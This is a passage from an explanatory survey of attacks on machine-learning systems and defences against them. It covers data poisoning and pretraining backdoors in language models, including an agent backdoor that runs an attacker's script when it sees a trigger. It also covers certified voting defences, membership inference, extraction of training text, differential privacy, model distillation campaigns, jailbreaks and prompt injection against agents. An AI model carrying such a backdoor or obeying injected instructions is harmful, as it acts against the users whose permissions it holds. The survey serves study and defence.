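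The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share in two other settings. In one, a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters learned to switch from English to German after a trigger. In the other, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a finished chatbot, to obey harmful requests that came with a trigger. Increasing the clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

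Souly and colleagues did not show that a backdoor planted in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, survives the later stages that turn a model into an assistant, and further pretraining on clean data slowly weakened their language-switching backdoor. They also did not test complicated behaviours, models with more than 13 billion parameters, or ways of getting poisoned documents into a real training set. The figure of 250 documents therefore applies to making a model produce gibberish after a fixed phrase, and other behaviours may need many more.

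### What 2026 added

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often text in public comments would reach a training set. They found comments on 3.4 per cent of the web pages they sampled. In simulations, 71.9 per cent of planted comments survived when software extracted the text from the page, and 5.5 per cent of those passed the filters for language and quality. The chance that one attempt succeeds is therefore

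0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013.

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 comments, which automated posting makes possible. But the planted comments averaged 37.5 words, while the documents in Souly and colleagues' study averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments might not be enough. Graf and colleagues also found that rewriting the training text with a language model, as some developers do, removed the gibberish attack, but about two-thirds of false claims survived.

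The researchers then planted a preference, such as for one car maker over its rival, in models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. When 0.1 per cent of the training tokens were poisoned, the largest model favoured the attacker's choice 19.0 percentage points more often than a clean model did. After ordinary instruction training on clean data, this difference fell to 2.6 points. The smallest model kept much more of the effect, with the difference falling from 18.6 points to 7.4.

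In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found the opposite trend with a more dangerous behaviour. They trained models to work as agents that run commands on a user's computer. The backdoor made the agent download and run a script from the attacker's server. They poisoned 0.1 per cent of a 100-billion-token pretraining set, then put each model through three stages of clean training: worked examples, human preferences, and practice on command-line tasks.

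With an ordinary trigger (file paths containing a particular company's name), the attack succeeded on 13.1 per cent of prompts for the model with 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9 per cent for the one with 1.7 billion and 92.7 per cent for the one with 4 billion. A prompt counted as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command, so a single attempt would succeed less often. The agent almost never produced the command without the trigger, and it scored about the same as a clean model on ordinary tasks.

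With the ordinary trigger, the attacker also doesn't need to control the model's later inputs, which NIST listed as a requirement for backdoors, because the victim's own files can contain the trigger. A rare string of characters, which the attacker would have to place where the agent reads it, worked on only 10.5 per cent of prompts for the largest model.

The form of the poison mattered even more. Documents that described the backdoor as a fact about how systems behave produced the 92.7 per cent result, whereas sample conversations that showed an assistant obeying the trigger produced 3.2 per cent. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean training replaces a habit of responding more easily than it corrects a false belief.

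At 0.1 per cent, the poison amounted to roughly half a million documents. With 2,500 documents and the rare trigger, the attack worked on 1.4 per cent of prompts in a single training run, so their results do not mean that 250 documents can take over an agent. It is still unclear whether larger models keep backdoors better, because one of the two studies planted a general preference and the other planted a fixed command tied to a trigger. Neither study tested a model near the size of current commercial ones.

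Other evidence on whether later clean training removes poisoning is also mixed. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 90 of the 4,500 examples (2 per cent) that taught a model to refuse harmful requests gave an attack success rate above 90 per cent. Training on clean human preferences then deactivated the backdoor, but the same kind of training left Hu and colleagues' backdoor almost unchanged. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) also finds that further training removes some poisons completely and leaves others in place.

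Unwanted text has already reached a public training set. Some website owners use a tool called Nepenthes to trap AI companies' crawlers in a maze of generated pages. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) reports finding one of these pages in FineWeb, a widely used collection of web text. The study had estimated that FineWeb's filters would keep 3 per cent of such pages, or about one of the 34 in the relevant crawl. Published poisoning attacks passed the filters nearly as often as clean text of the same kind.

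### Tampering with the model itself

An attacker who can change a model's weights does not need to poison any data. Grosse and colleagues found that many companies start from third-party models, so someone who uploads a popular model with a backdoor could reach many companies at once, and none of them would find anything wrong in their own training data. A malicious change to a training library could have the same result.

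A digital signature on a model file proves that nobody has changed the file since the publisher signed it. It doesn't protect users if the publisher planted a backdoor or started from a model that already had one. Testing finds a backdoor only if a tester happens to use its trigger, and cryptographers have shown how to build some backdoors that no efficient test can detect.

### Voting as a guarantee

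Some defences against poisoned data come with proofs. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, gave the first certificate for individual predictions against an attacker who can add or remove arbitrary training examples:

1. A fixed rule assigns each training example to one of k groups. The rule looks only at the example itself, so adding one example cannot move the others.
2. The owner trains a separate model on each group.
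3. Every model votes on a new input, and the label with the most votes wins.

An inserted or removed example changes one group and so at most one vote. In the worst case, a vote moves from the winning label to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. If the winner has n₁ votes and the runner-up has n₂, the result is safe against

⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t)/2⌋

insertions and removals. The brackets mean rounding down, and t is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 if it would go to the winner.

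Suppose 250 models vote, with 150 for "block", 70 for "allow" and 30 for other labels. After 39 insertions or removals, whatever the examples contain, the worst possible result is 111 to 109, so "block" still wins. A fortieth change could make it 110 to 110, and the tie rule would decide. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, a removal and an insertion, so the certificate covers 19 altered examples.

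The guarantee also holds when the owner's data is already poisoned. If the attacker made no more than 39 changes, training on the clean data would have given the same answer. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that the certificate also covers backdoors, because the models can vote on an input that carries a trigger like any other. It doesn't help if the trigger would have fooled the models without any poisoning.

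Levine and Feizi's results show how quickly the guarantee weakens on harder tasks. MNIST is a dataset of handwritten digits. The median certificate is the number of changes at which half of the test images still have a correct label and a valid certificate.

| Images | Groups | Training images per group | Clean accuracy | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 95.85% | 448 |
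| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 44.52% | None |

More groups allow a larger certificate, up to half the number of groups, but give each model less training data. With 250 groups, the individual CIFAR-10 models were right only 35.17 per cent of the time, so votes as clear as 150 to 70 were rare. With 1,000 groups, the ensemble got more than half of the images wrong, so it could not certify correct predictions for half of them, however small the certificate.

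The guarantee is much stronger if the attacker can change only labels. Each model can then learn from all the images but only its own share of the labels. With the labels split into 1,000 groups, this version had 89.02 per cent clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and a median certificate of 392 changed labels.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) enlarges the certificates by splitting the data into smaller pieces and giving each piece to several models. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that if a task takes n clean examples to learn, no method can tolerate more than about N/n poisoned examples in a training set of size N. If this is right, voting is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided that each model learns as efficiently as possible from its data.

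### Why language models lack this guarantee

To withstand 250 inserted documents, the winning answer would need a lead of about 500 votes, which requires at least 500 models. Dividing the 260 billion training tokens of Souly and colleagues' largest model among them would leave each with 520 million. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 26 million parameters instead of 13 billion. Making every model as capable as the original would take 500 times as much text and training compute. The owner would then have to run all 500 models to generate each token.

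Text also makes certificates harder to obtain, because changing one token changes the input the models use to predict the next. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) adapted voting to text generation and applied it only to the later, smaller stages of training. They divided 50,000 examples of software tool use into 500 groups and fine-tuned a separate copy of the same one-billion-parameter model on each group.

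For the median test case, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples, or 0.5 per cent of the data, to make the system call a different tool. The system chose the right tool 67 per cent of the time, up from 40 per cent without fine-tuning. An answer took 150 seconds on one graphics processor instead of 0.3 seconds, though running the 500 copies in parallel would shorten this. All the copies start from the same pretrained model, and the certificate does not cover poisoning of that model.

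Guarantees for free-form text were weaker. With 20 groups of human preference data and basic voting, an attacker who made nine changes could not alter the first token in 9.6 to 45.5 per cent of answers, depending on the model. On average, the guarantee covered less than one token at the start of an answer. Voting worked much better against actual attacks than the certificates guaranteed. When an attacker poisoned 10 per cent of the preference data, the highest success rate fell from 48.9 per cent against a single model to 5.7 per cent against the ensemble.

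Differential privacy offers another guarantee, but it weakens as the attacker adds more records.

### Filters, sources and federated learning

Most developers of large models rely on filtering, which judges examples by their content. Even a good filter may not be enough if the attacker needs only a fixed number of documents. If a filter catches 97 per cent of 10,000 poisoned documents, the remaining 300 are still more than Souly and colleagues needed. Clean-label images and Hu and colleagues' factual-sounding documents are also hard to tell from ordinary data. *SAGE* compares training examples with a set that someone must first verify.

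Provenance checks examine where data came from and whether it has changed. Carlini and colleagues recommended publishing a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint) of every picture in a dataset, so that developers can discard any picture that has changed since the dataset's creators collected it. Six datasets adopted this. Checking hashes completely prevents the attack through expired domains, but it also discards a lot of good data. In a 2018 dataset of 3.3 million pictures, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Most of the mismatches came from harmless changes such as resizing.

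For Wikipedia, they suggested holding each snapshot back for a day and then removing edits that trusted moderators had reversed. This would catch 90 per cent of vandalism, compared with 50 per cent for a five-minute delay. For web pages in general, nobody has a trustworthy original to compare with. Graf and colleagues propose treating comments separately from the rest of a page, which would stop their own attack but not a false article on the attacker's website.

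Robust aggregation limits each contributor's influence without inspecting their data. It is mainly used in federated learning, where many devices train a shared model on their own data and send changes to its weights to a central server, which normally averages them. Suppose four honest phones send changes of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 for one weight, and an attacker's phone sends −20. The average is −3.2, so one phone has reversed the direction of the change. If the server uses the median instead, the change is 1.0, in line with the honest phones.

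If attackers control fewer than half of the phones, the median must lie between the lowest and highest honest proposals. This guarantee covers one weight in one training step, not the behavior of the finished model. If honest proposals vary widely, an attacker can stay within their range and still plant a backdoor over many rounds. Using the median can also exclude the contributions of honest people whose data is unusual. Some federated systems encrypt each phone's changes for privacy and reveal only the total, so the server cannot take a median.

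## Extracting data and models, and what differential privacy guarantees

Even when a federated system encrypts each phone's model updates, an attacker who can query the finished model may be able to find out whether a particular record was in the training set, extract training text, or use the model's outputs to build a copy of it.

| Attack | What the adversary has | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
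| Membership inference | A candidate record, and the model's outputs or weights | Telling whether the record was in the training set more reliably than by guessing |
| Training data extraction | The model's outputs, and sometimes the start of a text | A training text, word for word or nearly so |
| Model extraction | Answers to many queries | A copy that behaves like the original, or some of its exact weights |

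### Membership inference

Learning that a person's record was in a training set can be enough to harm them. *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large ε Defend Against Practical Membership Inference Attacks?* (Lowy, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a genetic dataset of people with a particular diagnosis, where anyone who learns that a person is in the dataset also learns their diagnosis.

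Models usually have a lower loss on examples they trained on, but a low loss may also mean that a text is easy to predict. The likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), one of the strongest known, allows for this:

1. Train many reference models, each on a random half of a large pool of examples.
2. For the candidate record, compare the losses of the reference models that trained on it with the losses of those that didn't.
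3. Compute the target model's loss on the record and see which group it fits better.

The true positive rate is the share of members that the attack labels as members, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members that it labels as members. Researchers often summarise both as the AUC, the probability that a random member gets a higher score than a random non-member. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect attack gives 1.

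LiRA takes a lot of compute, so for years nobody knew how well it would work on language models. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters to find out. When each model made one pass over a typical amount of web text for its size, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699, and it was 0.553 for the largest model. When a model with 140 million parameters made ten passes over the same data, the AUC rose from 0.573 to 0.797.

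Attacks that use no reference models need less compute but do worse. Hayes and colleagues cite Duan, Suri and colleagues' *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) as evidence that these attacks often barely beat guessing. Some earlier studies reported an AUC of about 0.8, but their non-members were texts written after the model was trained. An attack can do well on that test by recognising recent texts rather than by detecting membership.

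Membership is also hard to define when documents inside and outside the training set share text. Suppose a developer leaves a press release out of the training set but includes fifty news articles that quote most of it. The press release counts as a non-member, so an attack that labels it a member is scored as wrong, even though the model has learned most of its text. Counting near copies as members would fix this case, but would require deciding how many words must match.

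### Extracting training text

The standard test of extraction prompts a model with the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from its training data and counts a success if the model outputs the other 50 exactly. Because the tester already has the text, this measures how much the model has memorised. An outsider who doesn't know what to look for would find less.

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to recover whole books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They counted only long passages that matched the book almost word for word. In their best runs, they recovered 95.8 per cent of the first Harry Potter novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 per cent from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 per cent from Grok 3 and 4.0 per cent from GPT-4.1. Gemini and Grok continued the text on request. The researchers needed a jailbreak for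 the other two, which is a prompt that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse.

Most of the researchers' runs on eleven books in copyright recovered 10 per cent or less of the book, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced nearly all of two of the books. The researchers mostly picked books that an open model was known to have memorised, and they used different settings for each model, so the figures can't be used to estimate how much of a typical book could be recovered or to rank the models.

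A famous novel probably appears in a training set many times, in full and in quotations. Text that appears only once is much harder to extract, even when an attacker can detect that it was in the training set. Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA scored as most likely to be in the training set of Hayes and colleagues' 140-million-parameter model, 713 were. The easiest of these to extract had a chance of about 1 in 100,000 per attempt, so an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90 per cent chance of extracting it.

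### The definition of differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the result of training. Let M be a training procedure that uses random numbers, so that it can produce different weights from the same data. Let D and D′ be two training sets that are identical except that one of them has an extra record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

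Pr[ M(D) ∈ S ] ≤ e^ε · Pr[ M(D′) ∈ S ] + δ.

The inequality must hold whichever of the two sets has the extra record. If ε and δ are both close to zero, training gives almost the same distribution of results with or without the record.

Training without randomness can't meet this definition unless it ignores the data. If adding a record changes the weights, the new weights have probability 1 with the record and 0 without it, so the inequality holds only if δ is 1.

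The δ term allows for rare failures. A procedure that published each record with probability δ would satisfy the definition with ε = 0, so δ should be much smaller than one divided by the number of records.

*Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the standard post-processing rule that no computation on a private result can weaken the guarantee unless it uses the data again. If the weights meet the definition, so do the model's answers, however many questions an attacker asks.

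### Private gradient training

The usual way to train a network with this guarantee is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). Each update has four steps:

1. Put each training example in the batch with a small probability q, independently of the others.
2. Compute the gradient g of each example separately, and shrink it to length C if it is longer: g ← g · min(1, C/‖g‖).
3. Add up the clipped gradients, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every entry, and divide by the expected batch size.
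4. Move the weights a small step against the result.

With C = 1, the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8), while (0.3, 0.4) stays as it is. However unusual an example is, it can change the sum by at most C, and the noise makes a change of that size hard to detect. (Researchers later borrowed this idea for randomized smoothing.)

An attacker may combine what many updates reveal, so the developer also has to account for the total privacy loss. The simplest method adds up the ε of every update. If each of 100,000 updates has an ε of 0.01, the total is 1,000, which is too large to give a meaningful guarantee. But the noise in each update is independent, so the total grows more like the square root of the number of updates. A standard theorem gives a total of about 32 for the same example, with δ at 10⁻¹⁰.

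Choosing batches at random also lowers each update's ε, because an example with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being in a batch usually has no effect on the update. Software called a privacy accountant calculates the total ε across updates more exactly, and the developer can choose the noise level σ before training to meet a target ε.

### What ε means for an attacker

The limit on membership inference follows directly from the definition. Let D contain the record and D′ lack it, and let S be all the results that would make the attacker say "member". The true positive rate is then Pr[ M(D) ∈ S ], and the false positive rate is Pr[ M(D′) ∈ S ], so

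true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ.

This holds for every possible attack, including one by an adversary with unlimited computing power who can read the weights and already knows every other record.

At a false positive rate of 1 per cent and ε = 1, the attacker can identify at most 2.7 per cent of members. At ε = 8 the formula gives 2,981 per cent, which sets no limit because it exceeds 100 per cent. Applying the definition to the results that make the attacker say "non-member" gives a limit of 99.97 per cent instead. The table shows the lower of the two limits and leaves out δ, which is normally tiny. Its last column shows the attacker's highest possible accuracy when members and non-members are equally common, which Lowy and colleagues give as 1/(1 + e^(−ε)).

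| ε | Most true positives at 1% false positives | Most true positives at 0.01% false positives | Most correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 0.011% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.027% | 73.1% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 0.074% | 88.1% |
| 4 | 54.6% | 0.55% | 98.2% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 29.8% | 99.97% |

The same inequality limits extraction. Suppose a random ten-digit account number appears in one training record and nowhere else. If the developer left that record out, an attacker who collected a million guesses from the model would have at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding the number. With the record in the training set, the limit rises to about 7 in 10,000 at ε = 2 and about 30 per cent at ε = 8. An attacker with only one guess would have less than one chance in three million even at ε = 8. A large ε can therefore protect a long secret even though it guarantees almost nothing about membership.

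### Why systems with a large ε often resist attacks

Companies often deploy systems with ε of 7 or more, and known membership attacks tend to fail against them. Lowy and colleagues attribute this partly to real attackers knowing less than the differential privacy guarantee assumes. The guarantee assumes an adversary who has every record except one, whereas a real attacker may know only that the data came from, for example, the customers of one insurer.

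One analysis assumes an attacker who has a list of twice as many people as the dataset contains and knows that the developer drew half of them at random. Against this attacker, a basic private method with ε = 7.5 can give the same protection as ε = 0.1 would in the worst case, which limits correct guesses about who is in the dataset to 52.5 per cent. That figure holds only for certain groups of people, and the protection is weaker when a group contains outliers, whose records have more distinctive effects. The analysis also covers only single uses of two simple methods, whereas DP-SGD adds noise thousands of times.

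The privacy accounting for DP-SGD is also conservative. It assumes the attacker sees the weights after every update, but most attackers see only the final model or its outputs.

Resistance to known attacks is weak evidence that a defence works if those attacks hardly work on unprotected models. LiRA's AUC on Hayes and colleagues' largest model was 0.553, close to the 0.5 of random guessing, so a defence had little room to reduce it. Tests on more vulnerable models have been less reassuring. *Stolen Memories* (2019) describes a white-box attack on models trained with differential privacy at various values of ε, and concludes that the practical benefits of a large ε "cannot be taken for granted".

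### VaultGemma

In 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters trained from scratch with DP-SGD. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports a guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Under this guarantee, an attack with a false positive rate of 1 per cent can identify at most 7.4 per cent of the members of the training set.

A "member" here is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. The developers cut long documents into several sequences and packed short ones together, so the guarantee doesn't cover everything one person wrote, or even one whole document. It also treats repeated sequences as separate records. The developers sampled most sources fewer than three times, but some documents up to seven times. By the general rule for groups of records, ε grows in proportion to the number of copies, so seven identical sequences would have an ε of 14. The guarantee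 gives no meaningful protection to a phone number that appears on thousands of web pages.

The δ is less strict than it looks. The training data contained 13 trillion tokens, or about 13 billion sequences, so δ is roughly one divided by the number of sequences. The stated δ alone wouldn't rule out a procedure that published one or two sequences at random, though DP-SGD doesn't do this.

Private training needs very large batches. VaultGemma used batches of about 518,000 sequences, with σ = 0.614. Across the model's billion weights, the noise in each averaged gradient had a total length of about 0.04C. With batches of 1,000 and the same σ, the noise would have been about 19C long, while a clipped gradient is at most C long. Training took 100,000 updates on 2,048 of Google's chips.

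The developers tested about a million pieces of training text with the standard extraction test. They found no memorised text, even when they counted continuations that differed from the original by up to 10 per cent. Every earlier Gemma model had memorised a detectable amount.

The cost was a large loss of quality:

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E, easy science questions | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
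| HellaSwag, choosing how a passage continues | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| TriviaQA, general knowledge | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

Sinha and colleagues compare VaultGemma's usefulness to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier. Gemma 3 is newer in other ways too, so privacy may not explain the whole difference.

*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) compared VaultGemma with Gemma 2 2B, which was trained on the same data mixture but has about twice as many parameters. Both models wrote encyclopedia articles on scientific topics, and software checked each claim against Wikipedia. On average, 39.5 per cent of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.3 per cent for Gemma 2. GPT-2 scored 39.1 per cent, even though the Wikipedia articles were written after its training ended.

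Some of this loss follows from the guarantee itself, because a model that hardly depends on any one sequence can't reliably learn a fact that appears in only one. Ramesh and colleagues trained the small model GPT-2 on invented facts and varied how often each appeared. Without differential privacy, the model learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. With ε = 30, it needed 60 appearances per pass, and with ε of 13 or less it learned none even at that rate. These thresholds probably don't apply to VaultGemma, because a larger training set allows larger batches, which reduce the noise per example.

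No larger language model trained from scratch with this guarantee seems to have appeared in 2026. In a June conference talk, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, Sinha (2026) still used VaultGemma as the example of private training at production scale.

Many developers instead take an ordinary pretrained model and use DP-SGD only for fine-tuning, which can reduce the loss of quality. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) applies this to a code-completion model that learns from private code. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 6 billion parameters on new Wikipedia articles about AI. Before fine-tuning, 32.9 per cent of the model's claims were correct. Fine-tuning raised this to 37.7 per cent without privacy and 33.8 per cent with ε = 16. With ε = 8 the score was 31.6 per cent, so the model had apparently learned nothing useful about those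 topics. Private fine-tuning also leaves the pretraining data unprotected, as Sinha and colleagues warn.

### Copying a model

Differential privacy protects training records, but it does not stop a competitor from copying the model. By the post-processing rule, a copy trained on VaultGemma's answers would have the same guarantee for the original training data.

Some attackers want a model's exact weights. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) recovered the whole final layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20 in queries. That layer turns a fairly short list of numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary, which leaves a pattern in the scores that reveals the list's length, 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage. The paper estimated that recovering the same layer of the larger gpt-3.5-turbo would cost under $2,000. The attack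 did not recover the other layers, which do most of the computation.

Most attackers only need a model that behaves like the original. They can send the original examples they already have or, as *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes, generate queries and use the answers to improve the next ones. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, and developers routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own models.

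Competitors now do this on a very large scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to three Chinese companies, which had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. Also in September, a joint cybersecurity advisory from the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of similar campaigns.

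These figures count attempts to copy Claude and don't show how closely any copy matches it. Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than the companies collected.

No guarantee comparable to differential privacy exists against model extraction. A developer can hide the influence of any single training record and still have a useful model, though with some loss of accuracy. But every useful answer depends on the model, so answers that revealed almost nothing about it would also be useless to customers.

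Providers therefore rely on limits and monitoring. A limit on queries per account is weak protection when attackers have thousands of accounts. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. That is about 860 a day per account, which a customer running automated agents might also reach. When Anthropic banned one group of accounts, Alibaba moved its traffic to another.

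Anthropic also looks for coordinated behaviour across accounts, checks some users' identities and shows summaries of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text. The three agencies recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers, but a provider that suspects the wrong customer would give that customer worse answers. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, 2025) likewise treats the balance between security and usefulness as an open problem.

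These measures can still make copying harder. According to Anthropic, the Chinese company Zhipu stopped trying to copy Claude Fable's cybersecurity skills after stronger safeguards interfered with its attempts. Anthropic says Zhipu's employees then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. This is why the agencies want providers to share information about such campaigns, though Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, doubts that the United States can stop them.

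## Language models and agents: attacks with no size limit

A competitor may need millions of exchanges to copy a language model, but a user may need only one to make it break a rule, and that user can write anything. The insider at the photo service had to stay within ε of a given picture, and the certificates against evasion all depended on a limit of that kind. Nobody has a good equivalent for text. The number of changed words is a poor measure of how much an attacker has changed the meaning, because adding "not" to a sentence reverses its meaning, while replacing every word may leave it intact.

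Often there is no original text to stay close to anyway. If a chatbot should never explain how to make a certain poison, any message that gets the explanation out of it is a successful attack, whether the message is one line or a whole book. A guarantee would have to take this form:

for every text a that fits into the model's input, Harmful(f(a)) is false.

A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ different texts of 100 tokens, and these cover every subject people write about. Verifiers can handle enormous sets of images only because the images in each set are nearly the same.

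It is also hard to measure how often a chatbot gives "harmful" answers. A program can count an image classifier's mistakes because each photo has a correct label, but a question to a chatbot has many good answers, so someone has to judge whether a particular answer would really help someone poison a person.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

In a jailbreak, the user is the adversary and looks for wording that gets round the model's training to refuse. In prompt injection, the user is usually the victim. A third party hides instructions in an email, a web page or a file, and the model follows them when it reads that material on the user's behalf. (Researchers call this indirect prompt injection when they want to distinguish it from instructions that the user types.)

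A customer who gets a company's support chatbot to write malware has jailbroken it. If the customer instead writes a complaint that causes an employee's AI assistant to send out other customers' records when it reads the complaint, the attack is a prompt injection.

The first attacker gets some text, which may be available elsewhere, while the second gets to use someone else's permissions. How useful those permissions are depends on what the model can do. If it only answers questions, injected instructions can spoil an answer. If it is an agent, meaning a model that can use tools such as an email program or a payment service, it can carry out the instructions.

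A typical agent works in a loop. A program sends the model one long sequence of tokens containing the developer's instructions, the user's request and a description of the tools. The model outputs either an answer or a request to use a tool. If it requests a tool, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the sequence and sends everything back. Markers show where each part begins, but the model treats the parts differently only because it learned to in training, and nothing forces it to. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) traces the vulnerability to this shared input, which has no reliable boundary between instructions and data.

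Websites once had a similar problem with databases. If a program pasted a visitor's text into a database command, the visitor could add commands. Programmers solved this by sending the command and the text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. Nobody has managed the same separation for language models, partly because people want models to understand instructions inside documents, such as recipes or to-do lists.

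Jailbreaks exploit the same weakness. The developer sets rules through text in the input sequence and through training, and the user's text can work against both. Jailbreaks would still be possible even if the model perfectly separated instructions from documents, because the user is allowed to give instructions.

### Harder to define, solve and evaluate

*Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers have moved from a toy problem they could not solve to real problems that are worse in every respect. Two of its four authors, Carlini and Tramèr, had spent years breaking defences for image classifiers.

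Attacks on language models and agents are harder to define than attacks on image classifiers because people can disagree about whether an attack succeeded, and the attacker's options have no clear limit. An attacker can even retrain a downloaded model. Doing this to an image classifier would be pointless because it only ruins the attacker's own copy, but retraining a language model can get it to reveal dangerous information. An attack can also appear to succeed without telling the attacker anything new, as when a user pastes in a harmful text and gets the model to repeat it.

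Attacks on language models are harder to optimise than attacks on images because gradient methods such as PGD work badly on text. An attacker can change a pixel slightly, but can only swap a token for another one, with unpredictable effects. Harm also has no formula that could be used as the loss, so researchers maximise a substitute, such as the probability that the answer begins by agreeing to help. Rando and colleagues report that such searches tend to produce gibberish, and that skilled people still find stronger attacks by hand.

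The lack of a strong automatic attack hurts defenders as much as attackers, because adversarial training needs one at every step. Without it, developers mostly train on attacks they already know, and collecting more of those may not help. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports a case in which training on more injection attacks made agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection may contain the same attack many times.

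Evaluation is harder because researchers commonly use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. Many of these judges count anything other than a refusal as a success for the attacker. If a model refuses 40 of 100 requests, gives useless answers to 45 and gives dangerous ones to 15, the measured success rate is 60 per cent instead of 15. The measured rate can also be too low if the defence is a filter that works much like the judge. The filter blocks nearly everything the judge would have flagged, so the rate falls almost to zero, however many harmful answers both miss.

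Testers also have to check that a defended model is still useful, since a model could be perfectly safe just by refusing every request. Companies often change their models without announcing it, so another team may be unable to repeat a test.

It is easier to judge whether a prompt injection succeeded than whether a jailbreak did. If the attacker wants the agent to send an email, evaluators can check a log to see whether it did. Rando and colleagues accept this, but there is still no limit on the attacker's text, and most tests use simulated offices and banks that are simpler than real ones.

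### The case for optimism

Rando and colleagues discuss several replies to their own argument. One is that the problems look harder only because researchers are now working on real ones. Researchers could define a toy version of jailbreaking, for instance by limiting the attacker to a short added passage of fixed length, but most have preferred to study realistic attackers. This reply is a fair explanation of why progress is hard to measure, but it gives no reason to expect progress. The paper recommends continuing to study real vulnerabilities where the harm is clear, and choosing small, precisely defined problems when the aim is scientific understanding.

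Rando and colleagues largely agree with others that newer models resist typical attacks better than older ones, but they see hardly any improvement in the worst case. The worst case matters most to a bank whose attacker is willing to work on one message for a month.

Companies also surround their models with filters and monitoring, which reduce harm. One objection is that these defenses rely partly on secrecy, which goes against Kerckhoffs' principle and keeps outsiders from testing them properly.

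The most interesting reply is that preventing one behaviour everywhere may be simpler than classifying everything correctly. An image classifier should output "guacamole" for a picture of guacamole but not for a picture of a cat, so the right output depends on the input. A chatbot must never give instructions for building a bomb, whatever the user wrote, so the defender could ignore the input and check only the output.

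Rando and colleagues reply that a model can express the same knowledge in many forms. A user can split a dangerous question into several innocent ones and combine the answers, none of which has to look harmful.

That answer is strong for knowledge but weak for actions. A program can't check a rule like "Never help a poisoner", but a few lines of ordinary code can enforce "Never send company files to an outside address", no matter what text has reached the model. Rando and colleagues see little hope of principled defences for language models, but they are mostly pessimistic about the model itself. An agent also has a program around the model, and that program can block the model's actions.

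### Limiting the system

Many designers of agents therefore assume that the model will sometimes obey the wrong text, and try to limit the consequences. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, doesn't expect anyone to solve prompt injection permanently. The programmer Simon Willison considers a filter that catches 99 per cent of attacks practically worthless for security, because the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 1 per cent chance of getting through, 300 attempts give the attacker a 95 per cent chance of at least one success.

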